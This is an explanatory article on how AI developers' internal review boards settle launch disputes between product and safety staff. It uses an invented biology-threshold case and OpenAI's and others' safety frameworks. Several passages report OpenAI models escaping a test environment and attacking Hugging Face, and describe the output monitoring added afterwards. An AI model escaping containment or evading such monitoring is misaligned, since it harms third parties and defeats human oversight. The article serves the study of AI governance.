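# Internal review boards at AI developers and disputes between product teams and safety staff

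## What do product teams and safety staff disagree about, and what can a review body do?

Before companies decide whether to release a large AI model, they test it for dangers, such as whether it could help someone attack a computer network or make a pathogen, and add safeguards like filters. At several large developers, a standing group of employees reviews the case before that decision. Such a group is a review body, whatever the company calls it.

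Internal review boards hear disputes between product teams and safety staff. The product team builds and launches a model or feature, and includes the executives who set the launch date. Safety staff evaluate risks, build safeguards or write safety policy. The two groups usually resolve their disagreements themselves. When they can't, someone has to decide the matter before the launch date, or the launch goes ahead by default.

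### An invented launch dispute

In an invented case, a developer plans to release a model in five days. The developer has a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. The framework sets a capability threshold for biology, which is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. The model reaches the threshold if it raises the share of untrained people who can write a workable laboratory plan by at least 25 percentage points. If it does, the developer may release it only with a filter that "reliably" blocks questions about dangerous pathogens.

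Safety staff gave 40 volunteers a harmless planning task that stands in for work on a pathogen. Of the 20 who had the model's help, 11 passed, compared with 7 of the 20 who had only a search engine. That gain of 20 percentage points is just under the threshold for extra safeguards. But with so few volunteers, the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the result) runs from about −10 to +50 points. The model may be no help, or it may give twice the help that triggers the safeguards. Safety staff also spent a week trying to get past the developer's filter and succeeded twice, and engineers fixed both holes. The safety staff now want three more weeks to test another 120 volunteers, and the product team wants to keep the Tuesday launch date.

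This looks like one argument about a date. It is really five arguments, and they need different things to resolve them.

The two sides disagree about a fact, whether the model has crossed the threshold. More data should help, though less than one might expect, because four times as many volunteers would only halve the width of the interval. If the gain stayed at 20 points, the new interval would run from about 5 to 35, which still includes 25. The larger test would settle the question only if the estimate moved substantially, down towards 5 or up towards 45. So the product team has a fair point when it says that everyone may be having the same argument in three weeks. The safety staff can answer that a range of 5 to 35 is still a much better basis for a decision than one that reaches 50.

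The product team may also argue that the threshold hardly matters because the filter is already in place. The disagreement is then about whether the safeguards are adequate. The product team emphasizes that both holes in the filter have been closed, while safety staff expect a third because two appeared within a week. More testing would help here too, but it would have to test the filter, and the 120 volunteers would contribute nothing to that.

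Even if both sides agreed on every number, they could still disagree about whether to accept the risk that remains with the filter in place (the residual risk). No experiment can resolve this, because it is a judgement about how much possible harm the model's benefits justify. Most of the people who would suffer the harm do not work for the company and are not in the meeting.

The two sides also disagree about what the written policy means. Under the framework, the extra safeguards apply if testing "shows" that the model has reached the threshold. The product team reads this literally and concludes that the safeguards do not apply, because testing has not shown that. The safety staff think the drafters meant the safeguards to apply unless testing rules the danger out. Any ruling on this will also apply to the next model. The word "reliably" is similarly ambiguous.

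The remaining disagreement is about time and resources, and the two sides can bargain over these without changing their minds about the danger. The product team could offer to pay for faster recruitment and get a smaller test done in ten days, or to release the model on Tuesday with biology answers switched off.

People don't say which of these arguments they are having, and they may not know. It helps to ask the product lead whether she would still object if the three-week delay did no harm. If she wouldn't, her objection is about time. It also helps to ask the head of safety whether he would sign off if a larger test had a result of zero. If he would still refuse, he is worried about something else, perhaps the filter or how much risk the company should take, and testing with more volunteers won't change his mind.

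### The quarrel at OpenAI and Anthropic

Disagreements of this sort are under way at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The debate covers whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

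The dispute is only partly between researchers and executives. Researchers and other employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety, and several said that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. But the employees also disagree with each other. Some think controlling the models is a technical problem that they can fix, while others are unconvinced and want training to stop. Executives have also voiced much of the same worry in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on pacing the frontier.

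Compared with the invented case, the dispute over whether the problem can be fixed is about facts and safeguards. The charge that executives prefer profits is about residual risk, but it also questions their motives. The dispute also involves time. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had accepted a delay in the early training of a recent model to allow more security work, and OpenAI's spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow releases.

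The Axios account draws on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind, so it seems safe to conclude that the disagreement is real and serious. But "many employees" is not a count, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than those who don't. Mills also doesn't follow a single contested launch from the first objection to the decision, so her account is evidence of conflict but gives little information about how any review body handled it.

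California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a harsher version of the complaint to court on 16 November, when he sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's models carried out the attack after breaking out of a test environment. Bonta alleges that the cause was an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI has replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified.

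Some of the staff who object have considerable power without any formal role. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes top researchers whose skills are so scarce that they can challenge executives openly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some of them had criticised it. Most of Curi's examples concern lobbying and company policy, so it isn't clear that the same leverage would stop a launch. But the day before her article appeared, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi treats as a signal about how much dissent the company will tolerate. A junior evaluator with a worrying test result is easier to replace and so has far less leverage, which is one reason to want a review body.

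### Who stands between the two sides

In the invented company, the head of product and the head of safety first try to settle the dispute themselves. If they fail, they take it to the review body, which has, say, seven senior employees from research, security, law and policy. The dispute can then go to the chief executive, who may well have approved the release date, and after her to the directors, who can replace her. Directors often give detailed work to a board committee, a small group of directors. A board committee on safety can have a confusingly similar name to the review body, but its members are directors rather than staff.

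People higher up this chain have more authority but usually less technical knowledge. The person who ran the volunteer test knows exactly how weak it is, but the directors, many of whom work part-time, will probably see a one-page summary written by somebody else.

Four other kinds of body resemble a review body and do different work.

Members of an outside advisory council typically meet a few times a year and advise on general direction. Management can ignore their advice or not ask for it. Nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, the maker of the Taser, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting them. Outsiders can speak more freely than employees, but they depend on the company for most of their information. An internal body can find things out easily, but management can dismiss its members or dissolve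 it.

University research ethics boards (called institutional review boards in the US) examine proposed studies on people before the studies start, so their timing is similar to that of a launch review. But they exist mainly to protect the participants in a study, and in the invented dispute the danger is to strangers, not to the 40 volunteers.

Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on whether particular posts stay up on Facebook and Instagram. Its separate legal structure consists of a trust that Meta funds and a company that contracts with the members. The board therefore has more formal power than most advisory bodies, but over a narrow question that comes up after publication. Its case work doesn't include deciding whether Meta may launch an AI model.

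The fourth kind so far exists mostly as a demand. The day after the Axios account appeared, Senator Mark Kelly called for "independent examiners in these companies" (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). Such an examiner would have an outsider's independence and an insider's access, but Kelly did not say in his brief remark whether the examiner could stop anything.

### What happens if they still disagree?

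A review body's title is a poor guide to what it can do, since a "council" may have the power to stop a launch and a "decision board" may only give advice. It is usually more informative to look at what happens when the review process ends and the product team and safety staff still disagree.

| Role or step | If the two sides still disagree at the end | In the invented dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | The body helped them look for an agreement and has no power to impose one. | Both sides reject the ten-day test and the release without biology answers. The mediator can do no more. |
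| Recommendation | The body gives a reasoned opinion to someone else, who decides. | The body advises waiting. The chief executive makes the decision. |
| Adjudication | The body decides after hearing both sides, and its decision binds them. | The body grants the three weeks, refuses them, or sets its own terms. |
| Veto | The body can stop the action but cannot order one. | The body stops Tuesday's release. It cannot make anyone run the larger test. |
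| Escalation | Someone passes the unresolved dispute to a higher level. | The head of safety takes it to the chief executive, and perhaps to the directors. |
| Override | A higher authority sets aside what the body recommended or decided. | The body grants three weeks and the chief executive launches on Tuesday anyway. |

The top four rows describe powers that a body can hold. Escalation and override are actions people take on a dispute or its result, and they change how much those powers matter. If the chief executive can override an adjudication at any time without giving reasons, the decision binds the two teams but nobody above them, and for her it is close to a recommendation. Conversely, a chief executive who has never gone against her review body's advice has given it something like the power to decide, though she can still change her mind.

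A review body that can only veto launches has less power than one that can adjudicate disputes, though the two are easily confused because both can block a launch. A body with only a veto cannot correct excessive caution. If safety staff refuse to sign off and the body thinks they are being unreasonable, it can decline to use its veto, but it cannot order the launch to go ahead. It also cannot order the work that might end the dispute, so it may have to stop the same release several times while nobody runs the test that would resolve the matter.

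A review body can have different powers over different questions. It might decide what "shows" means in the framework but only advise on whether the residual risk is acceptable. So it makes more sense to apply the test to each of the five disagreements than to the body as a whole.

### The default outcome

Mediation looks like the weakest entry in the table because a mediator cannot impose anything. How weak it is depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens to the launch if nobody resolves the dispute.

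Even when a mediator has no power, the agreement the two sides reach is likely to depend on what happens if they don't agree. If the release goes ahead on Tuesday unless both sides agree to move it, the product team loses nothing by rejecting every compromise and waiting. If the release cannot go ahead until both sides have signed, the safety staff can wait, and the product team has a reason to pay for faster recruitment or accept a narrower release.

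A review body that only advises still has some control over the timetable if the launch has to wait for its opinion. Its members have time to read the test results and ask for more, and the chief executive has to see their reasons before deciding. If the launch doesn't have to wait, the opinion may arrive after the product is released.

OpenAI describes a process in which a model waits by default. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. The company also mentions holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But this is OpenAI's own general account of its process. Requiring a review is weaker than requiring the reviewers' approval, and the company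 adds only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of directors.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk, as used in other safety-critical industries. This would set the default at an earlier point, since a run without the documentation would stop. The proposal calls for similar care in reading, because OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and is still working on the framework. Any such rule also needs someone with the authority to find the documentation inadequate,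 since a team could otherwise comply just by writing it.

Delaying a release can be the riskier choice. If the new model replaces an older one with a worse filter, a three-week delay keeps the worse filter in use for three more weeks. Stopping a release also leaves the model running inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." At least one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased at the time. A default that covers only public release leaves internal use undecided, so a developer needs to choose a default for each stage.

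The hypothetical developer's framework has no rule for a dispute that is still open on launch day. Engineers have scheduled the release for Tuesday morning, and it will go ahead unless someone with the authority to cancel it does so. The safety staff have five days to find out who has that authority.

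## Who has the last word at the large AI developers?

At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision on a launch or names someone else to make it, and the board of directors may reverse that decision. These rules are in an appendix to the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last revised on 15 April 2025. Several smaller decisions come before the final one, and the chief executive doesn't make all of them.

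OpenAI's review body, the Safety Advisory Group, consists of company leaders from different departments. It deals only with risks of what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas where a model could contribute to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development.

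Many disputes fall outside this process. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the areas it tracks and said it would handle the subject through its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. If safety staff think a new voice feature will make lonely users dependent on it, the framework doesn't entitle them to a hearing before the group, though they may have some other way to object.

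### What the advisory group decides

The invented biology dispute would be well within the group's remit, since the framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. If it were unclear whether the framework applied, perhaps because the product was a modest update to an older model, the group would make the final decision rather than just advise. A model that it excluded would not go through the later steps. The group also approves the threat models, which describe how someone could use an AI system to cause severe harm.

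OpenAI then assesses what the model can do. It runs automated tests on every covered model and compares the results with preset scores that indicate the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or recommend a "deep dive", which might involve expert attempts to misuse the model, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. The test with 40 volunteers and the larger one that the safety staff want would probably both count as deep dives.

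A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The threshold has no number, so a gain of 20 percentage points wouldn't fall just short of it, as it does in the invented case. The group would have to judge whether 20 points is meaningful, taking into account how good the test was. This avoids a dispute over 20 versus 25 points, but the two sides can argue just as long about what counts as meaningful.

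The product team and safety staff would have less reason to argue over whether testing must "show" danger or rule it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document, which the company wrote mainly for regulators, says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The volunteer test in the invented case rules out very little. If the group followed the same practice, it would treat the model as High, and the product team would then have the stronger reason to pay for a larger test. But OpenAI gives this as an example of what it has done, and doesn't promise to do it every time.

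The argument would then move to the filter. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the residual risk. For each safeguard, OpenAI also commits to choosing how to measure it and what level it must reach. The invented company did neither, so its staff have only the word "reliably" to judge the filter by.

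The choice of measure could nearly settle the dispute. OpenAI's examples include how much effort testers need to get past a safeguard and how quickly engineers repair a known hole. If testers get past a safeguard twice in one week and engineers promptly repair both holes, the result looks bad by the first measure but good by the second. It is sensible for the company to choose before testing starts, because once the results are in, each side will know which measure it prefers.

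Once it has both reports, the group has three options:

- It can find that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and recommend deployment.
- It can ask for further evaluation of how well the safeguards work.
- It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend stronger ones or different conditions for the release.

In the invented dispute, these would correspond roughly to launching on Tuesday, spending longer attacking the filter, and launching with biology answers switched off. None of them is a flat refusal. If the group finds the safeguards inadequate, under the framework it should recommend what would make them adequate. The group also commits to keeping its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. This pushes it towards the compromises a mediator might suggest, although it advises the chief executive and has no duty to get the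 two teams to agree.

The group's members may also disagree among themselves, in which case the chair decides for the group. The chief executive could therefore receive a recommendation that most members opposed, and the framework doesn't require the chair to say so.

### What the chief executive can do with the advice

All of the group's recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether to launch, accepts any residual risk, and can reject the group's recommendations or decide without its participation. OpenAI explicitly says the group cannot "filibuster", a term from the US Senate, where members can prevent a vote by keeping a debate going.

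There is a good reason for such a rule. Without it, the group could hold up a launch indefinitely by asking for more tests, which would in effect give it a veto without requiring it to say that the model was unsafe. But OpenAI's rule is broader than this problem requires. It sets no minimum time for the group to read the reports, so it applies even if the group has had them for only an afternoon. A narrower rule could have let the chief executive go ahead only after a deadline had passed.

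A model with High capability must have adequate safeguards before release, but the chief executive can decide that they are adequate over the group's objection or without waiting for its opinion.

Whether a release breaches the framework therefore depends partly on what the chief executive believes. Releasing a High model would seem to violate the framework if the chief executive agrees with the group that its safeguards are inadequate, but not if the chief executive concludes, against the group's advice, that they are adequate. Even this distinction is unclear, because leadership can accept "any residual risks" and OpenAI doesn't say how much risk is too much.

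Safety staff who object to an override have limited recourse under these rules. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, and OpenAI commits to investigating these reports appropriately. But an employee who only thinks the chief executive misjudged the evidence has no violation to report. The framework gives neither that employee nor the advisory group a right to appeal to the directors.

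OpenAI's product team can also make an argument that wasn't available under the invented developer's policy. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It reasons that the danger already exists by then and that its own caution does less to reduce it. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI doesn't say who decides whether these conditions are met. Presumably leadership does, on the group's advice, since it makes "all final decisions".

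### What the directors can do

The board is above the chief executive and has a Safety and Security Committee. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and require reports and information from leadership. The board can then reverse a decision, order a different course of action, or both. In the invented dispute, the directors could stop Tuesday's launch and also order the test with 120 more volunteers.

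The committee's power to act alone is less clear. When OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent body under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, it wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", and that this included authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. This could mean that the committee can delay a release by itself, or only together with the other directors. The 2025 framework gives the power of reversal to the board. The difference matters when a decision has to be made at short notice, because four people are much easier to assemble than a full board.

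To reverse a decision, the directors also have to know about it. In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said that the advisory group would send its reports to leadership and the board at the same time, according to ETV Bharat, an Indian news site. In the 2025 version, the group's recommendations go to leadership, and the committee receives "visibility into processes" and can ask for more. The framework no longer includes the promise to send reports to both at the same time, though OpenAI may well still do so.

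The change is easy to miss because the main rule has stayed the same since 2023. In a safety update OpenAI published between the two versions, the group still recommends, leadership decides and the board oversees. But simultaneous reports let the directors see an unfavourable recommendation before the chief executive has acted on it. Without them, the directors depend more on the chief executive, whose decisions they oversee. When OpenAI reorganised the committee, it did say that company leadership would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. Those briefings are useful, but leadership chooses what to emphasise in them.

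The framework doesn't require the directors to conduct their review before a launch, and it sets no time limit for that review. If the chief executive overruled the group and the committee found out only after the launch, the board would have to decide whether to withdraw a product that people were already using. It could still withdraw a model that OpenAI runs on its own servers. But if the company had published the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy, people who had downloaded them could keep using the model.

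### A second framework, for regulators

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach, and the new document refers readers to the older one's appendix for details of who decides on deployment. The chief executive therefore has the final decision under both.

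The newer framework covers more kinds of harm, and smaller ones. Its definition of risk includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses, whereas the older framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. It also has a category for harmful manipulation, which again covers part of the persuasion problem. OpenAI calls its approach to that category exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit it better than testing beforehand. Safety staff who wanted to delay a launch over manipulation could now cite this category, but they would have no firm threshold.

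OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for internal use or release. OpenAI doesn't say there who approves it, but does in the other framework. The company also records why it considers the risk acceptable, informed by recommendations from the advisory group and, where available and appropriate, from outside experts.

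OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union, and its board of directors now oversees systemic risk there. The Irish company is responsible for complying with the EU code, so its directors would have their own reason to object to a risky launch. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the directors can stop a European release, or what happens if they and the chief executive disagree.

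OpenAI also has different processes for changing the two documents, which matters because a dispute about a rule can end with a new rule. The advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides in the usual way. The chief executive therefore has the final decision on both individual launches and the standard for launches, though the board can reverse it. The advisory group, several department heads or executive leadership can propose a change to the newer framework, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish them with reasons within 30 days.

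### Astra and the rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that most of the text dates from December 2023 and, according to the company, no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, gave two developments as the background to its new safeguards: the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The new version does not appear to be out as of late November, so the decision rights of April 2025 still seem to apply.

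In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model reached it. But on 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

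The order matters because the 2025 text has no finished standard for such a model. Its examples of safeguards are for the High level. For Critical cyber capability, OpenAI committed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Its pause in work on Astra in August is in keeping with that commitment, but somebody then had to write the standard when the model was already finished or nearly finished. The invented developer would be in a similar position if it had to define "reliably" in the five days before launch, when everyone involved knew which definition would permit the release. Under the framework's general rule, the chief executive would also have the final decision on the standard.

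The Hugging Face attack exposed a different weakness, because it happened when nobody was asking to release anything. Under the framework, OpenAI reviews a model during development if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model might pose a severe risk at that stage. That works only if the forecasts are good. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. If staff don't expect a model to be dangerous, they are unlikely to start a dispute about it, and the advisory group has nothing to consider.

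To fix this, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for certain models, so it no longer depends on somebody raising a concern. Software now checks each fragment of text the model generates and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model, and has applied it since 7 August whenever Astra runs with access to tools. It adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. A research team that wants to avoid that cost must argue for an exception, whereas previously the safety staff would have had to argue for the monitoring. The company also put on hold its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened safeguards and worked on the new framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

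The advisory group's role in the stage-by-stage reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November is unclear. Under the 2025 framework, the group receives a Capabilities Report on every covered model, but under the November post, determinations only "may be reviewed" with it. This may just be loose wording for a general audience, or it may mean that other staff now settle routine cases and refer the hard ones to the group. That would be reasonable, given how many models move from one stage to the next, but it would give considerable power to whoever decides which cases are hard. An evaluator who disagrees with a routine determination would need a way to bring it to the group.

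In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies they considered responsible for overseeing safety there: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a "Mission Advisory Council". The council appears in neither of the two frameworks. It may be newer than they are, or it may advise on wider matters and have no part in launches. Either way, the published frameworks probably don't give a complete picture of who has influence.

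### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

OpenAI modelled part of its procedure on Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and noted in 2025 that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel those in that policy. But the two companies made different choices about who decides, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta made others. The table compares the frameworks of 2025. Developers revise these documents often, and Anthropic has since replaced the version described, so the table shows the kinds of arrangement that companies have tried and may not reflect who signs off today.

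| Developer | Who made the final decision on a release | What this meant for a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designee, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | The group could be overruled or left out. The board could reverse the decision. |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | An officer responsible for the safety policy shared the decision. |
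| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body, which had to find the safety case adequate | A body approved the release, where OpenAI's only advised on it. |
| Microsoft | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Staff presented a case for release, and the officers accepted or rejected it. |
| Meta | A leadership team | The team could approve, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. |

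Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee whose job is to see that the company carries out its safety policy. Under the May 2025 version of that policy, staff sent a report on a model's capabilities to this officer and the chief executive, who decided whether it had shown that the model was below the relevant threshold. If they chose to go ahead with a launch, they informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust had no vote on the launch, but its power to elect directors gave its members some indirect influence.

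The policy made the chief executive and the officer share the launch decision but had no rule for a disagreement between them. If both had to agree, the officer could veto a launch, a much stronger power than OpenAI's advisory group has. If the chief executive's view prevailed, the officer was only an adviser. The text supports either reading, but the second may be closer to how a real disagreement would have ended, since the chief executive is the more senior of the two.

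Google DeepMind's wording came closest to giving a review body the power to decide. A model that had reached one of the company's critical capability levels could be released generally only after the appropriate governance body had found the safety case adequate. However, Google named several internal councils that might be involved in such approvals and did not rank them, so a product team and a safety team could have disagreed about which council was the appropriate one.

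Meta's leadership team could approve the release, ask for more information or require further safeguards. OpenAI's advisory group has almost the same three options, but it only advises, so a request for another three weeks of testing would have been a decision at Meta and a recommendation at OpenAI. At Microsoft, too, executives with the authority to act on the evidence weighed it at the last step. Because these executives are the review body, there is no separate body for them to override, but safety staff who lose the argument have lost it to the people they would otherwise have appealed to.

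## What happened in the disputes that became public?

Six disputes, five at OpenAI and one at Meta, have become public in some detail since 2022. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from former employees, reporters' unnamed sources and opposing lawyers, all of whom have reasons to stress what went wrong. The companies have responded, but often only in general terms.

### The Deployment Safety Board

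Before OpenAI had its Safety Advisory Group, it shared a review body, the Deployment Safety Board, with Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a reply to questions from the British government. The two companies set up its procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Staff prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found and how they had tested for them, sometimes with outside evaluators. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4, and Microsoft then ran its own safety review of each finished product. Microsoft didn't explain what would happen if the two companies disagreed.

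Critics have made three allegations about this board. They concern whether anyone consulted it and whether OpenAI's directors got a truthful account of its answers. None of the three is that the board refused a launch and was overruled.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The New Yorker also investigated the episode in 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports a similar account from Ronan Farrow, one of the magazine's two reporters on the story. He said Toner asked for the documentation and found no approval for the most controversial features.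 Toner could catch the discrepancy only because the safety board kept records and she asked for them.

At about the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the safety board had reviewed it. Altman briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning the test, according to a New Yorker passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Tasha McCauley, another director, heard of it when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

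It is less clear who let the test go ahead. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman allowed it, but Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports that OpenAI had advised against it and Microsoft proceeded anyway. The claim that Altman failed to tell the directors is better supported, since both the Journal and the New Yorker reported it. Microsoft's spokesman first told the New York Times that the test hadn't involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that it had.

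Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the India test in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model had not posed a huge risk. She was concerned that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". A company that skips the review whenever it thinks a model is harmless is relying on the judgement that the review was supposed to check. Mowshowitz thinks the test did more damage than that, because the chatbot's conversations ended up in the data used to train later models. Under cross-examination, Campbell also agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company.

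The remaining allegation concerns whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, needed a review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a sworn video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". The Journal's investigation had described what seems to be the same exchange and named the model as GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's lead lawyer denied giving that advice, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

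Mowshowitz, one of Altman's harsher critics, thinks that skipping the board for this model "was not crazy". He objects to the false report of legal advice. That seems right. An executive can openly exempt a minor update if the rules allow it, and answer for it later, but if he says that the lawyers have already decided, a colleague who might have objected thinks there is nothing left to discuss.

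Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, reports that Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, who replied that a board of directors could not accept such conduct. But Schizer was assuming that Molo's facts were true. Murati's reported testimony is about what Altman told her and doesn't establish that the model was released without a safety review.

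Altman answered in general terms in court, denying that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" and saying he believed he was honest and trustworthy, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI argued the suit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor of xAI. Musk has an obvious interest in the outcome, but OpenAI's argument doesn't bear on whether Murati's account is accurate.

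The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with them. They reinstated him within days, after most of the staff protested, and Toner and McCauley left the board. The episodes with the safety board were part of the case against him, but probably not the decisive part. Mowshowitz considers it worse that Altman, by the Journal's account, falsely told one director that another wanted Toner to leave. In May 2026 the jury in Musk's suit found for OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The suit was about whether OpenAI had improperly become a for-profit company, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told anyone about the safety board.

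This is the only one of the six cases with sworn testimony, and Microsoft also confirmed the India test. The evidence on GPT-4 Turbo is weaker than the number of reports suggests. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had compiled a file of complaints about Altman, largely from screenshots of Murati's messages, so she may be the source of both his file's account and the testimony. Only the lawyer's denial is clearly independent. Murati now runs a rival company, but she told the court that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, as Khaleej Times reports in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. That makes it harder to dismiss her as someone who was out to remove him.

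### The week of testing before GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations and interpret images, in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), it timed the event to upstage Google, which was about to show new features for its own chatbot. The dispute was much like the one in the invented case, over how much time the safety tests should get, but here the launch date took priority.

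Three unnamed people told the Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. Before testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party, according to the Post's report, which the Sun Journal carried. The year before, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously.

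The tests came from the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the Safety Advisory Group should have made a recommendation before the launch. No public record shows what it recommended or whether any member asked for more time.

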